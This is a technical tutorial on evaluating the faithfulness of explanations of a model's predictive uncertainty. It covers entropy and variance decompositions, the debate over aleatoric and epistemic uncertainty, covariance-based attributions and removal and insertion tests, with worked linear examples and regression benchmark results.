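# Testing whether explanations of a model's uncertainty are faithful

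## What an explanation of uncertainty claims and what it can be checked against

Many machine-learning models return an answer along with a number that measures their uncertainty about the input. An explanation of uncertainty identifies the parts of the input that contribute to that uncertainty, such as pixels in an image, entries in a patient's record or sentences in a document. A doctor could use it to decide where to look more closely, and a developer to decide what data to collect next. These methods are recent, and when Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) presented theirs in *Getting a CLUE*, they knew of only one earlier method, from 2017. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, found that researchers still tested such methods on different tasks with different metrics, which makes the results hard to compare.

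Suppose a classifier is given a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small scanned digits. The loop at the top is not quite closed, so the digit could be a 4 or a 9, and the classifier gives each about half the probability. An explanation method then produces a heat map in which red is meant to mark the pixels that contribute most to the uncertainty, and the red lies on the gap in the loop. A person would hesitate over the same gap, but that is only weak evidence that the map is right. The classifier may be unsure because the stroke is thicker than most strokes in its training data, and a method that coloured every ambiguous-looking stroke without using the classifier would have produced the same picture. Testing the map therefore requires comparing it with something other than a person's impression of it. Several comparisons are possible, and they can lead to different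 conclusions about the same map.

### A number for how unsure the model is

Predictive uncertainty is a number, computed from a model, that measures how unsure the model is about its output for one input. For a classifier the usual choice is Shannon entropy. If the model gives the $K$ classes the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, then

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log_2 p_k .$$

The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, the maximum is 1 bit.

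One such number can cover two different situations. The widely used survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. She can be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or she can estimate it at 20 percent but be very unsure of that estimate because she has little data. The first case illustrates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and would remain even with more data of the same kind. The second illustrates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the forecaster or the model has not learned and which more data could reduce. What counts as noise depends on what the data record. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a tablet that recorded the order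 of the pen strokes might settle whether the writer meant a 4 or a 9, even though more scans would not.

To estimate the two parts, practitioners use an ensemble: several models, or several random versions of one model, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. A deep ensemble consists of networks that started training from different random weights. In Monte Carlo dropout there is only one network, and the user runs it repeatedly on the same input, each time with a different random set of units switched off (a "dropout mask"). If $M$ members give the predictions $p^{(1)},\dots,p^{(M)}$ with average $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits exactly into two terms:

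$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{expected entropy}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{mutual information}} .$$

The mutual information is the average divergence of the members' predictions from their mean, so it is zero when all members agree. The standard reading, restated in the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), treats the expected entropy as the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and the mutual information as the epistemic part.

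Variance splits in a similar way. For a single class to which member $m$ gives the probability $p^{(m)}$, the total variance $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ equals the mean of $p^{(m)}(1-p^{(m)})$ plus the variance of $p^{(m)}$ over the members. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts this version because it avoids some of the objections to the entropy version. Suppose that two members judge the digit, and that 4 and 9 are the only classes:

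| Probability of "4" from the two members | Total entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Total variance | Mean of p(1−p) | Variance over members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 and 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so total entropy and total variance stay the same. Only the share due to disagreement between members changes, and the two formulas give different shares. For members at 0.9 and 0.1, disagreement accounts for 53 percent of the entropy but 64 percent of the variance.

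The table also shows why the name of a measure is a poor guide to its content. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, set out to explain the variance of the members' outputs,

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y_m-\bar y)^2 ,$$

where $y_m$ is the output of member $m$ and $\bar y$ the average output. Schiller and colleagues do the same, using the probability of the predicted class as the output when the task is classification. Both groups call $s^2$ predictive uncertainty. In the variance split, however, it is only the epistemic part. When both members answer 0.5 it equals zero, so an explanation of $s^2$ has nothing to account for on an input where the entropy is at its maximum.

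### Why the split is disputed

Researchers accept the arithmetic of the decomposition but disagree about whether expected entropy tracks noise in the data and mutual information tracks missing knowledge.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compared two states of belief about a two-class problem. A learner that has seen no data might treat every value between 0 and 1 as an equally likely probability for the positive class. The formula gives this learner 0.28 bits of mutual information and 0.72 bits of expected entropy, although one would expect nearly all its uncertainty to be epistemic. A learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two, certainly positive or certainly negative, knows more, yet its mutual information is the full 1 bit. They concluded that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather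 than ignorance. Expected entropy also depends on how much the learner knows, because it averages over the learner's current beliefs. When they trained models on growing shares of a dataset, from 1 to 100 percent, the aleatoric estimate started high and fell in three of four cases, although they had expected it to rise toward a constant level.

The two parts of the entropy decomposition are also strongly correlated in larger models. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, applied the decomposition to twelve uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in that dataset, but they estimated that amount at 0.45 or less. A heat map of "epistemic" uncertainty from one of these models may therefore differ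 little from a heat map of "aleatoric" uncertainty, and the explanation method would not be the cause of the similarity.

Small ensembles add an arithmetical limit. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) proved it for two classes and used simulations for more. If two members give one class an average probability of 95 percent, the total entropy is 0.29 bits. The furthest apart they can be is 100 and 90 percent, which makes the mutual information 0.05 bits, or 18 percent of the total. A hundred members could reach the same average with 95 certain of one class and 5 certain of the other, and all 0.29 bits would then be mutual information. For $N$ members, the expected entropy and the mutual information constrain each other whenever the expected entropy is below $1/N$ bits. Deep ensembles commonly have five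 to ten members, as Wimmer and colleagues note, so on confident predictions a low epistemic share may reflect the ensemble's size more than the model's knowledge.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, used a small counterexample to show that "the mutual-information term" and "the part that more training data would remove" cannot both define epistemic uncertainty. In the example, all training inputs come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips. In a second region the label always equals a hidden bit, and the training data carry no information about that bit. For a query in the second region, the mutual information is 1 bit and the aleatoric part is zero. More data from the first region never reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation from the second removes it. Young also proved that the disagreement within a real ensemble can fall to zero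 while the true epistemic term stays positive, and that under another training regime the disagreement depends on the scale of the random initial weights, which a developer chooses.

This literature offers two kinds of reply, and both start from the loss function, the rule that assigns a penalty to each prediction. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) treat the aleatoric term as an estimator of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited further data, and the epistemic term as an estimator of the uncertainty that would go away. They warn that these estimates can be highly inaccurate, and they would let the loss of the decision at hand determine the measure. In *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) are less critical of the existing formulas. They derive many of them from one theorem, in which the chosen loss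 fixes both terms, so entropy-based and variance-based measures can disagree without contradiction because they use different losses. The theorem also includes a bias term, the distance between the average prediction and the true distribution, which nobody can compute from the model alone.

The dispute over how to interpret mutual information limits what we can conclude from a correct explanation. Mutual information is a well-defined function of an ensemble's outputs under any interpretation, so an explanation of it can still be accurate or inaccurate. But Young's counterexample shows that even when a perfect explanation identifies pixels that raise the mutual information, more training examples with such pixels may not help.

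### Three forms of explanation

An uncertainty attribution scores each input feature for its contribution to the predictive uncertainty. The heat map of the digit is an uncertainty attribution whose features are pixels. Such an attribution implies that changing high-scoring features will affect the uncertainty more than changing low-scoring ones.

A counterfactual explanation of uncertainty is a changed version of the input on which the model would be more certain. Antorán and colleagues look for a small change that keeps the input realistic. For an image of a digit, the result might be a 9 with its loop closed. Running the model once on the new image shows whether it is more certain, but not whether the change addresses anything that made the original hard.

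Verbal explanations give the reasons in sentences. In *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, Sun and colleagues (2025) worked with language models that judge a claim against several pieces of evidence. Their method, CLUE (unrelated to Antorán and colleagues' method of the same name), generates text about which passages conflict or agree and how this drives the model's uncertainty. Sentences have no scores to rank, so a test has to rely on what the text mentions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes this work, assumes that a faithful explanation should mention the words that shift the model's uncertainty.

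Attributions add a complication, because a feature's contribution is defined only relative to a reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the choices that every such method makes, explicitly or implicitly, including the reference input and what it means for a feature to be absent. For example, one map may score the pixels of a digit relative to a blank image, and another relative to the average training image. The two maps can differ without either being wrong, because they measure different things about the same model.

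An explanation of uncertainty is also different from uncertainty about an explanation, which is the variation among explanations of the same prediction across ensemble members or random seeds. The two are easy to confuse because Bley et al.'s method computes the first from the second. It explains each member's prediction separately and takes the covariance of those explanations as the explanation of $s^2$. Bley and colleagues prove that if each member's scores add up to that member's output, the entries of the covariance matrix add up to $s^2$.

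Leaving out the off-diagonal terms of the matrix can attribute uncertainty to features when the prediction has none. Suppose two linear models each predict the weighted sum of two features, both with the value 1. One model has the weights 3 and 1, the other 1 and 3. Both predict 4, so $s^2$ is zero and there is no predictive uncertainty to explain. But each feature's contribution has variance 1 across the models, and the covariance between the two contributions is −1. The full matrix sums to $1+1-1-1=0$, which matches $s^2$. The diagonal alone gives each feature a score of 1, which correctly describes how much the explanations vary but misstates the predictive uncertainty. Bley and colleagues test both the diagonal and a summary that keeps the off-diagonal terms, while Schiller and colleagues define the uncertainty attribution as the diagonal. Readers of such a map should therefore check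 which version it shows.

### The model, the data and the reader

An explanation of uncertainty can agree or disagree with the model's own uncertainty function, with the true noise in the data, and with what people expect.

The uncertainty function, $u(x)$, maps any input $x$ to a value of the chosen measure. Fidelity, also called faithfulness or correctness, is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model arrives at that value. The only way to test fidelity is to compare the explanation with the model. This requires no labels or human judges, because anyone who can run the model can evaluate $u$ on as many altered inputs as they like. However, running the model shows only which values it produces, not how it produces them, and two different mechanisms may produce the same values on every input tested. A failed test is therefore more informative about an explanation than a passed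 one.

Measuring the true noise in the data takes information from outside the model. Mucsányi and colleagues used the disagreement of several human annotators over each image as a stand-in. Almost all the uncertainty estimates in their benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with it, and an explanation that reflected one of those estimates perfectly would match the disagreement no better. Antorán and colleagues instead drew artificial data from a generator whose noise they could compute. They had good reason to look beyond the model, because following the gradient of the uncertainty can turn an unclear digit into a speckled image about which the model is certain. That counterfactual is accurate about $u$, since the uncertainty does fall, but it has nothing to do with what made the digit ambiguous.

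An explanation is plausible when it agrees with what people expect. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) distinguish between requiring that an explanation make sense to a user and requiring that it accurately reflect the model, and they measure only the second. In *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Yang, Du and Hu (2019) make the same distinction between fidelity and what they call persuasibility, and warn that trying to satisfy people can produce explanations that persuade users instead of interpreting the system.

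Expectations about uncertainty can also be unreliable. Schiller and colleagues describe a model of house prices that relies heavily on floor area. An exceptionally large house is an outlier, so its area makes the prediction uncertain, but the area is also the main reason for the high predicted price. They use this example to challenge an earlier evaluation, which assumed that a feature that causes uncertainty should count against the prediction. They raise a related objection to experiments that disturb one feature and then look for it in the attribution. Because these experiments rely on a prior belief about where the uncertainty should come from and do not examine the model's internals, they argue that a good score does not measure correctness.

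The comparisons give different results most clearly when the model is badly calibrated. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80 percent of the answers to which it gives a probability of 80 percent are correct. An explanation can be faithful even when the model is badly calibrated, because calibration is a property of the model and fidelity is a property of the explanation. Suppose that every annotator reads a certain digit as a 7, but the classifier splits its probability between 7 and 1 because of a speck that the scanner left in the corner. A map that colours the speck is faithful, although most people would take it for a mistake of the method because the speck doesn't make the digit ambiguous. A map that coloured the short bar at the top of the 7 would look far more sensible but would be false. Anyone who trusted it would also miss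 the defect in the classifier, which the faithful map exposes.

Overconfidence produces the opposite case. Suppose annotators split evenly between two labels for an open-looped digit, which is 1 bit of noise, while the classifier gives 99 percent to "9", for an entropy of 0.08 bits. A map that marks the gap in the loop as a major source of uncertainty agrees with the annotators and with common sense, but it misdescribes the classifier, which has almost no uncertainty to attribute. Wimmer and colleagues advise reading uncertainty estimates only together with the model's accuracy and calibration. The same advice applies to explanations of those estimates, because an explanation can score high on fidelity even when the estimate is a poor guide to when to trust the model.

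### What to fix before a test

A fidelity test needs a definite $u(x)$, which means specifying both the measure of uncertainty and the component. Bickford Smith and colleagues show how to derive the measure from the decision at stake. If the user needs a single number and the loss is squared error, the matching measure is the variance; if the user needs probabilities and the loss is logarithmic, it is the entropy. A test that tracks entropy can give a low score to an attribution that correctly explains $s^2$, because the two quantities respond differently to the same change. The choice of component matters for the same reason. In the table above, a change to the image that moved the members from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 would reduce the mutual information from 0.53 bits to zero but leave the total entropy at 1 bit, so a tester who measured only the total would find no effect.

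Dasgupta and colleagues stress that measured faithfulness depends on the inputs used to measure it. An explanation system for an animal recogniser may reasonably ignore marsupials if people use it in North America, but not in Australia. The choice of inputs matters even more for uncertainty, because many test inputs may have almost none, and an average over all of them is a poor measure of faithfulness on the few that anyone would want explained. Testers can legitimately choose only the most uncertain inputs instead, but the score then applies to those inputs and not to the method in general. They should report which selection they made.

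With Monte Carlo dropout, $u(x)$ is random because each run draws new masks. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from 10 runs has a standard error of about 47 percent of its value, and one estimated from 50 runs has a standard error of about 20 percent. A tester who draws new masks after altering the input therefore cannot distinguish a modest effect of the alteration from random variation between masks. Using the same masks before and after solves this, because the same set of thinned networks processes both versions. The result holds only for that set, so the tester should repeat the comparison with other sets.

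The explanation method can also introduce randomness. Schiller and colleagues recomputed attributions with new seeds for a dropout network that predicts wine quality from eleven measurements. Three methods that use the network's gradients or internal activations ranked the features almost identically each time, with rank correlations of 0.96 or more. The correlation was 0.13 for LIME, which fits a simple model to randomly perturbed inputs, and 0.005 for a sampling-based version of Shapley values. A single fidelity score for either of those two methods would describe only one run, and another run could rank the features in an almost unrelated order.

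## Removing the blamed features and measuring uncertainty again

The most direct way to check an attribution against the model is to change the blamed features and run the model again. If the red pixels on the ambiguous digit keep the classifier unsure, replacing them should lower its uncertainty more than replacing the same number of other pixels. The removal test applies this idea to the whole ranking of features. Researchers first used it on explanations of predictions, under names such as pixel flipping, feature flipping and deletion. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed deletion and its reverse, insertion, in *RISE* (2018), a paper on explaining image classifiers. They wanted a measure that didn't rely on human judges, because people cannot tell whether an explanation has found the true cause of a model's decision.

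### From a ranking to one number

For an attribution of uncertainty, the test has five steps:

1. Compute the uncertainty $u(x)$ of the original input, and sort the features from the highest attribution score to the lowest. Negative scores come last.
2. Put a replacement value in the place of the top feature and compute the uncertainty again.
3. Replace the next feature as well, leaving the earlier replacements in place, and continue down the ranking.
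4. Plot the uncertainty against the number of replaced features and take the area under the curve.
5. Average the area over the test inputs.

Write $x^{(k)}$ for the input after the top $k$ of its $d$ features have gone. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) defines the curve for predictions as the model's output at each $x^{(k)}$. For uncertainty, $u$ takes the place of the output, and dividing by the starting value makes different inputs comparable:

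$$c_k=\frac{u(x^{(k)})}{u(x)},\qquad A=\frac1d\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{c_{k-1}+c_k}{2}.$$

The second formula is the trapezoid rule on a horizontal axis that runs from 0 to 1.

A lower area counts as more faithful because early drops in uncertainty reduce the area more than late ones. If the curve falls by an amount $\delta$ at step $k$ and the fall lasts, the area shrinks by $\delta\,(d-k+\tfrac12)/d$. With three features, the same fall shrinks the area by $0.83\,\delta$ at the first step, $0.5\,\delta$ at the second and $0.17\,\delta$ at the third. A ranking that puts the real sources of uncertainty at the top therefore gets a small area. However, the area depends only on how an attribution ranks the features, so an attribution that gives one pixel 99 percent of the blame gets the same area as one that gives it 2 percent if both rank the pixels in the same order.

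For predictions, the area is easy to interpret. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, deleted pixels from a photograph of an albatross and got an area of 0.27. They interpret this to mean that about 27 percent of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier can no longer recognize the bird at all. This interpretation doesn't work for uncertainty, because uncertainty can rise above its starting value during the test, which can make the area exceed 1.

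Each input needs $d+1$ evaluations of $u$, and each evaluation runs every member of the ensemble. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and ten networks, this comes to 7,850 runs. Testers therefore often remove features in blocks or stop early. When comparing explanation methods, they should use the same blocks for all of them. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) fixes the block at one window of the electrical signal so that no method benefits from its native resolution.

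The insertion test instead starts from an input in which every feature has its replacement value, then restores the original features in order, starting with the highest ranked. In *RISE*, the curve shows the probability of the class being explained, and a larger area under it is better because restoring the important pixels should raise that probability quickly. In the direct counterpart for uncertainty, restoring the most blamed features first should raise the uncertainty quickly, so a larger area is again better.

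Both tests depend on the replacement value, which is a large enough problem to need separate treatment.

### Explaining the variance with a covariance

Bley and colleagues used the removal test to evaluate their covariance method for explaining $s^2$. One step in the method's short derivation is a choice.

Expanding the square turns the variance into a weighted sum of products of outputs:

$$s^2=\frac1M\sum_{m} y_m^2-\bar y^2=\sum_{m,m'} b_{mm'}\,y_m\,y_{m'},\qquad b_{mm'}=\frac{\mathbf 1\{m=m'\}}{M}-\frac{1}{M^2}.$$

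Here $\mathbf 1\{m=m'\}$ is 1 when the two indices are equal and 0 otherwise. For two members, the sum is $\tfrac14y_1^2+\tfrac14y_2^2-\tfrac12y_1y_2$, which is a quarter of the squared difference between the outputs. If the explanation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the explanations, we only need a way to explain each product $y_m y_{m'}$.

When the members are linear models, multiplying two outputs gives a sum of terms that each contain a pair of features. Bley and colleagues therefore attribute the product to pairs of features. Let $R_{im}$ be the score that some ordinary explanation method gives feature $i$ for the output of member $m$. They assign the pair $(i,j)$ the score $R_{im}R_{jm'}$. Substituting this into the sum gives

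$$R_{ij}=\sum_{m,m'}b_{mm'}R_{im}R_{jm'}=\frac1M\sum_m (R_{im}-\bar R_i)(R_{jm}-\bar R_j),$$

where $\bar R_i$ is the average score of feature $i$ over the members. The right-hand side is the covariance of the two features' scores across the ensemble.

Bley and colleagues chose the rule for pairs and support it by showing which properties it preserves. The scores add up to $s^2$, and they prove that a feature with a score of zero for every member also gets zero here, both alone and in every pair. For linear models without a constant term, $R_{ij}=\mathrm{Cov}(w_i,w_j)\,x_ix_j$, where $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. A feature then adds uncertainty by itself only if it is present in the input and the members disagree about its weight. For piecewise linear networks, they also prove that $R_{ij}$ equals half the second derivative of $s^2$, multiplied by $x_ix_j$, when each member is scored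 by gradient × input, which multiplies each feature's value by the slope of the output with respect to it.

The formula for linear models also assigns no blame to a feature whose value is zero, however much the members disagree about its weight. In standardised data, zero is the training average, so the method cannot treat an average value as a source of uncertainty. In a separate study of electricity prices, Bley and colleagues avoided this by feeding the network four shifted copies of each input, $1-x$, $1+x$, $2-x$ and $2+x$, so that at least one copy always differs from zero.

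The derivation also restricts which explanation methods can supply the scores $R_{im}$. Schiller and colleagues point out that the method must be linear in the output and its scores must add up to that output, which excludes LIME and Shapley values estimated by random sampling. Their scores vary across members partly because each member's explanation has its own sampling noise, and that noise enters the covariance as if it were disagreement between the models.

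A matrix with a score for every pair of features is hard to read, and the removal test needs a single ranking. Bley and colleagues compare two ways of reducing the matrix to one score per feature:

$$r_i^{\text{diag}}=R_{ii},\qquad r_i^{\text{marg}}=R_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}R_{ij}.$$

The diagonal summary drops the interactions. Its scores are variances, which are never negative, so it cannot show that a feature lowers uncertainty. The marginal summary splits each interaction equally between its two features. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so each feature's half is one entry $R_{ij}$. The marginal scores add up to $s^2$ and can be negative.

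### Two linear models, worked in full

A case with two models and three features is small enough to check by hand. Model A has the weights (2, 1, 5) and model B has the weights (0, 2, 5). The input is (1, 1, 1) and the replacement value is 0, so each feature contributes its weight until the tester removes it.

| Feature | Contribution in A | Contribution in B | Average contribution | Diagonal score | Marginal score |
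|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The models predict 8 and 7, each half a unit from the mean, so the variance of the predictions is 0.25. The contributions of feature 1 deviate from their mean by +1 and −1, and those of feature 2 by −0.5 and +0.5, so their variances are 1 and 0.25 and their covariance is −0.5. The covariance appears twice in the matrix, so the entries sum to $1+0.25-0.5-0.5=0.25$, which equals the variance of the predictions. The marginal score is $1-0.5=0.5$ for feature 1 and $0.25-0.5=-0.25$ for feature 2.

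We now remove the features in the order of the diagonal scores. Without feature 1, the models predict 6 and 7, so the variance is still 0.25. Without features 1 and 2, they both predict 5, so the variance is zero, and it stays at zero after the last removal. Divided by its starting value, the variance follows the curve 1, 1, 0, 0, and the area under this curve is 0.50.

The marginal scores rank feature 3 above feature 2. After features 1 and 3 are removed, the models' predictions are 1 and 2, so the variance is the same as at the start. It reaches zero only after the last feature is removed.

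An explanation of the prediction would rank the features 3, 2, 1 by average contribution. Removing feature 3 leaves predictions of 3 and 2 and doesn't change the variance. Removing feature 2 as well leaves predictions of 2 and 0, which raises the variance to 1, four times its starting value.

| Source of the order | Features in order | Relative variance at the start and after each removal | Removal area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
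|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal scores | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.83 |
| Marginal scores | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 2.83 |
| Importance for the prediction | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 4, 0 | 1.83 | 0.50 |

Feature 3 contributes two thirds of the average prediction but none of the uncertainty, because the models agree about it. A map of which features matter for the prediction can therefore be a poor guide to which ones make the model unsure. Here, removing features in order of their importance for the prediction does worse than chance, with a removal area of 1.83 compared with an average of 1.39 across the six possible orders.

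The example also shows that removing a feature can raise the uncertainty. Feature 2 pushes the models' outputs apart in the opposite direction from feature 1, so it cancels part of their disagreement about feature 1 until it is removed. A rising curve therefore does not always mean that the test is defective or the input unnatural, since these models are linear and behave the same way at zero as at any other value.

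The marginal scores do badly in the removal test even though they are principled here. For linear models and a replacement value of 0, they are exactly the Shapley values of the variance. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes when the features enter one by one, over all possible orders. Hama and colleagues prove that sorting by Shapley value does not always give the best order for removal or insertion tests when features interact. Sorting this way does give the best order for models whose output is an increasing function of a sum of separate contributions, such as logistic regression. The variance of an ensemble does not have this form, because it squares a difference, and contributions can cancel before the squaring.

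Their analysis also shows why no fixed area corresponds to chance. For a function without interactions between features, the average curve under a random order is a straight line from start to finish, which would give an area of 0.5 here. In the example, interactions raise the average area to 1.39. They therefore recommend measuring the area relative to that straight line, and derive the area expected from a random order. A tester can also estimate this expected area by shuffling the order of the features many times on the same inputs.

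The insertion areas reverse the comparison between the two summaries. Restoring the features into an input of zeros in the marginal order gives relative variances of 0, 4, 4 and 1, with an area of 2.83, the highest of any order. The diagonal order gives 0, 4, 1 and 1 because it restores feature 2 early, which brings back the cancellation early. With the same models and input, the diagonal order is therefore the best of the six for removal, while the marginal order is the best for insertion.

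A further variant removes each feature alone. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* applies it to predictions, using the rank correlation between the scores and the drops that single removals cause. In the linear example, removing feature 1 or feature 3 alone leaves the variance at 0.25, and removing feature 2 alone raises it to 1. The rank correlation with these effects is 0.87 for the marginal scores and zero for the diagonal scores. A low removal area is therefore evidence only about how quickly the uncertainty disappears when someone removes features cumulatively in the given order.

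### Results on seven regression datasets

Bley and colleagues, whose paper later appeared in *Pattern Recognition*, ran the removal test on seven regression tasks. These covered temperature forecast correction, house prices in California, electricity prices in France, bicycle rentals in Seoul, wine quality, the release years of songs, and a simulated robot arm (kin8nm). For each task, they trained a deep ensemble of ten networks with three hidden layers. They then repeated the experiment with Monte Carlo dropout, using one network of the same size, a dropout rate of 0.1 and ten random masks. In both cases, they averaged the area over the 100 test inputs with the highest uncertainty. They replaced removed features with values resampled to fit the remaining ones.

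The scores for the covariance came from two methods, gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the output backwards through the network, and each unit divides its share among the units below it according to how much they contributed. Bley and colleagues used a variant of LRP that gives extra weight to positive contributions, which makes the explanations more stable.

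They compared these combinations with methods that explain $s^2$ directly, as if it were an ordinary output. Plain LRP needed an extra layer at the top of the network to compute the variance. Sensitivity analysis scores each feature by the slope of the uncertainty at the input. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a straight path to the input from a reference point, here the training average. The last method estimated Shapley values by sampling.

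| Explanation of the variance | Average area, deep ensembles | Average area, dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of LRP, diagonal | 0.269 | 0.354 |
| Covariance of LRP, marginal | 0.284 | 0.382 |
| Plain LRP | 0.288 | 0.398 |
| Covariance of gradient × input, diagonal | 0.291 | 0.371 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.303 | 0.438 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.333 | 0.422 |
| Plain gradient × input | 0.338 | 0.432 |
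| Covariance of gradient × input, marginal | 0.343 | 0.434 |
| Sensitivity analysis | 0.482 | 0.510 |

The covariance method with LRP and the diagonal summary has the lowest average area in both columns. For ensembles, its average is only 0.019 lower than plain LRP's, but its area is lower on all seven datasets. That consistency is better evidence than the average, since Bley and colleagues trained only one ensemble per dataset. With dropout, the method has the lower area on six datasets and ties on the electricity prices. For ensembles, choosing LRP over gradient × input matters more than using the covariance, since plain LRP has a slightly lower area than the covariance method with gradient × input, even when the latter uses its better summary.

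Sensitivity analysis does far worse than every other method. It uses slopes, which describe the effect of an infinitesimal change, but the test replaces a feature's whole value. A slope also does not account for how far that value is from its replacement. The benchmark does not include a random ordering of features, so it does not show whether sensitivity analysis did better or worse than chance.

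Bley and colleagues describe the advantage of their method as systematic, but kin8nm is an exception with ensembles. Sampled Shapley values have the lowest area there, 0.357, compared with 0.375 for the covariance of LRP with the diagonal summary. The marginal summary also does slightly better than the diagonal, at 0.372. With dropout, the diagonal summary has a lower area on kin8nm (0.535) than the marginal summary (0.541) or sampled Shapley values (0.603).

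They were surprised that the diagonal usually beats the marginal summary, since the diagonal ignores part of the matrix. They suggest that interactions are hard to assign to single features and depend more on the features' exact values. Each removal moves the input further from the one the method explained, so information about interactions becomes unreliable while the diagonal scores remain usable. The linear example fits this explanation. Feature 2 has a negative marginal score only because it offsets feature 1. Once feature 1 is removed, feature 2 has nothing to offset and is the only remaining source of disagreement.

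For gradient × input, the algebra adds a simpler reason. Applying it directly to the variance gives feature $i$ the score

$$x_i\frac{\partial s^2}{\partial x_i}=\frac2M\sum_m (y_m-\bar y)\,x_i\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial x_i},$$

which is twice the covariance between the feature's score and the output. The marginal summary is the covariance between the feature's score and the sum of all scores. If the scores add up to the output, the two rankings are identical, and the covariance method with the marginal summary does nothing that plain gradient × input does not already do. In networks with constant terms the scores add up only approximately, which fits the nearly equal areas in the table: 0.343 and 0.338 for ensembles, 0.434 and 0.432 for dropout. With gradient × input, then, the improvement comes from discarding the interactions.

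Schiller and colleagues later ran the removal test on diagonal scores from several explanation methods, again with resampled values on the wine data. For a dropout network, the areas were between 1.115 and 1.124 for LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input, compared with 1.209 for LIME and 1.219 for sampled Shapley values. This agrees with the theoretical objection to sampling-based scores, though the gap is modest. It is also compatible with the success of Shapley values on kin8nm, where Bley and colleagues applied them directly to the variance instead of taking their covariance. On MNIST, where Schiller and colleagues removed pixels by blurring them, the test hardly separated four methods, with areas between 0.745 and 0.749.

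The area is useful for ranking explanations within one experiment but not for comparing experiments. On the wine data with dropout, the covariance of LRP with the diagonal summary had an area of 0.489 in the benchmark of Bley and colleagues and 1.115 in that of Schiller and colleagues. The two benchmarks used different networks and different inputs. Schiller and colleagues drew their inputs at random instead of taking the most uncertain ones, and replacing features of an input that has little uncertainty may well add uncertainty.

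The same caution applies to comparisons between ways of measuring uncertainty. When Schiller and colleagues switched off random weights in the last layer instead of random units, the areas fell to between 0.891 and 0.947 on the wine data and to about 0.5 on MNIST. They count this as an improvement in correctness. But the change also replaced $u$, the function being explained, and the new function may fall more readily when features are removed. A comparison isolates the quality of the explanation only if it keeps $u$ fixed.

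### Images, and uncertainty that should rise

Images require some changes to the test. In *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) explained the entropy of image classifiers and blurred pixels instead of deleting them. They chose the amount of blur that made the classifier most uncertain about the fully blurred image. Blurring the whole image therefore leads to high uncertainty, whereas removing every feature in the linear example reduces uncertainty to zero. The uncertainty curve can fall while blurring hides the confusing pixels, then rise as the rest of the image disappears.

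They therefore record the best reduction so far. If $H(x^{(r)})$ is the entropy after blurring $r$ pixels, their uncertainty reduction curve is the average over images of

$$\max_{r\le k}\left[1-\frac{H(x^{(r)})}{H(x)}\right],$$

and higher values are better. The maximum prevents the late rise from spoiling the score, but it also hides harmful removals. In the linear example, the order by importance for the prediction quadruples the variance at the second step, while the marginal order leaves it unchanged. Both get the same reduction curve, 0, 0, 0, 1, because neither falls below the starting value before the last step.

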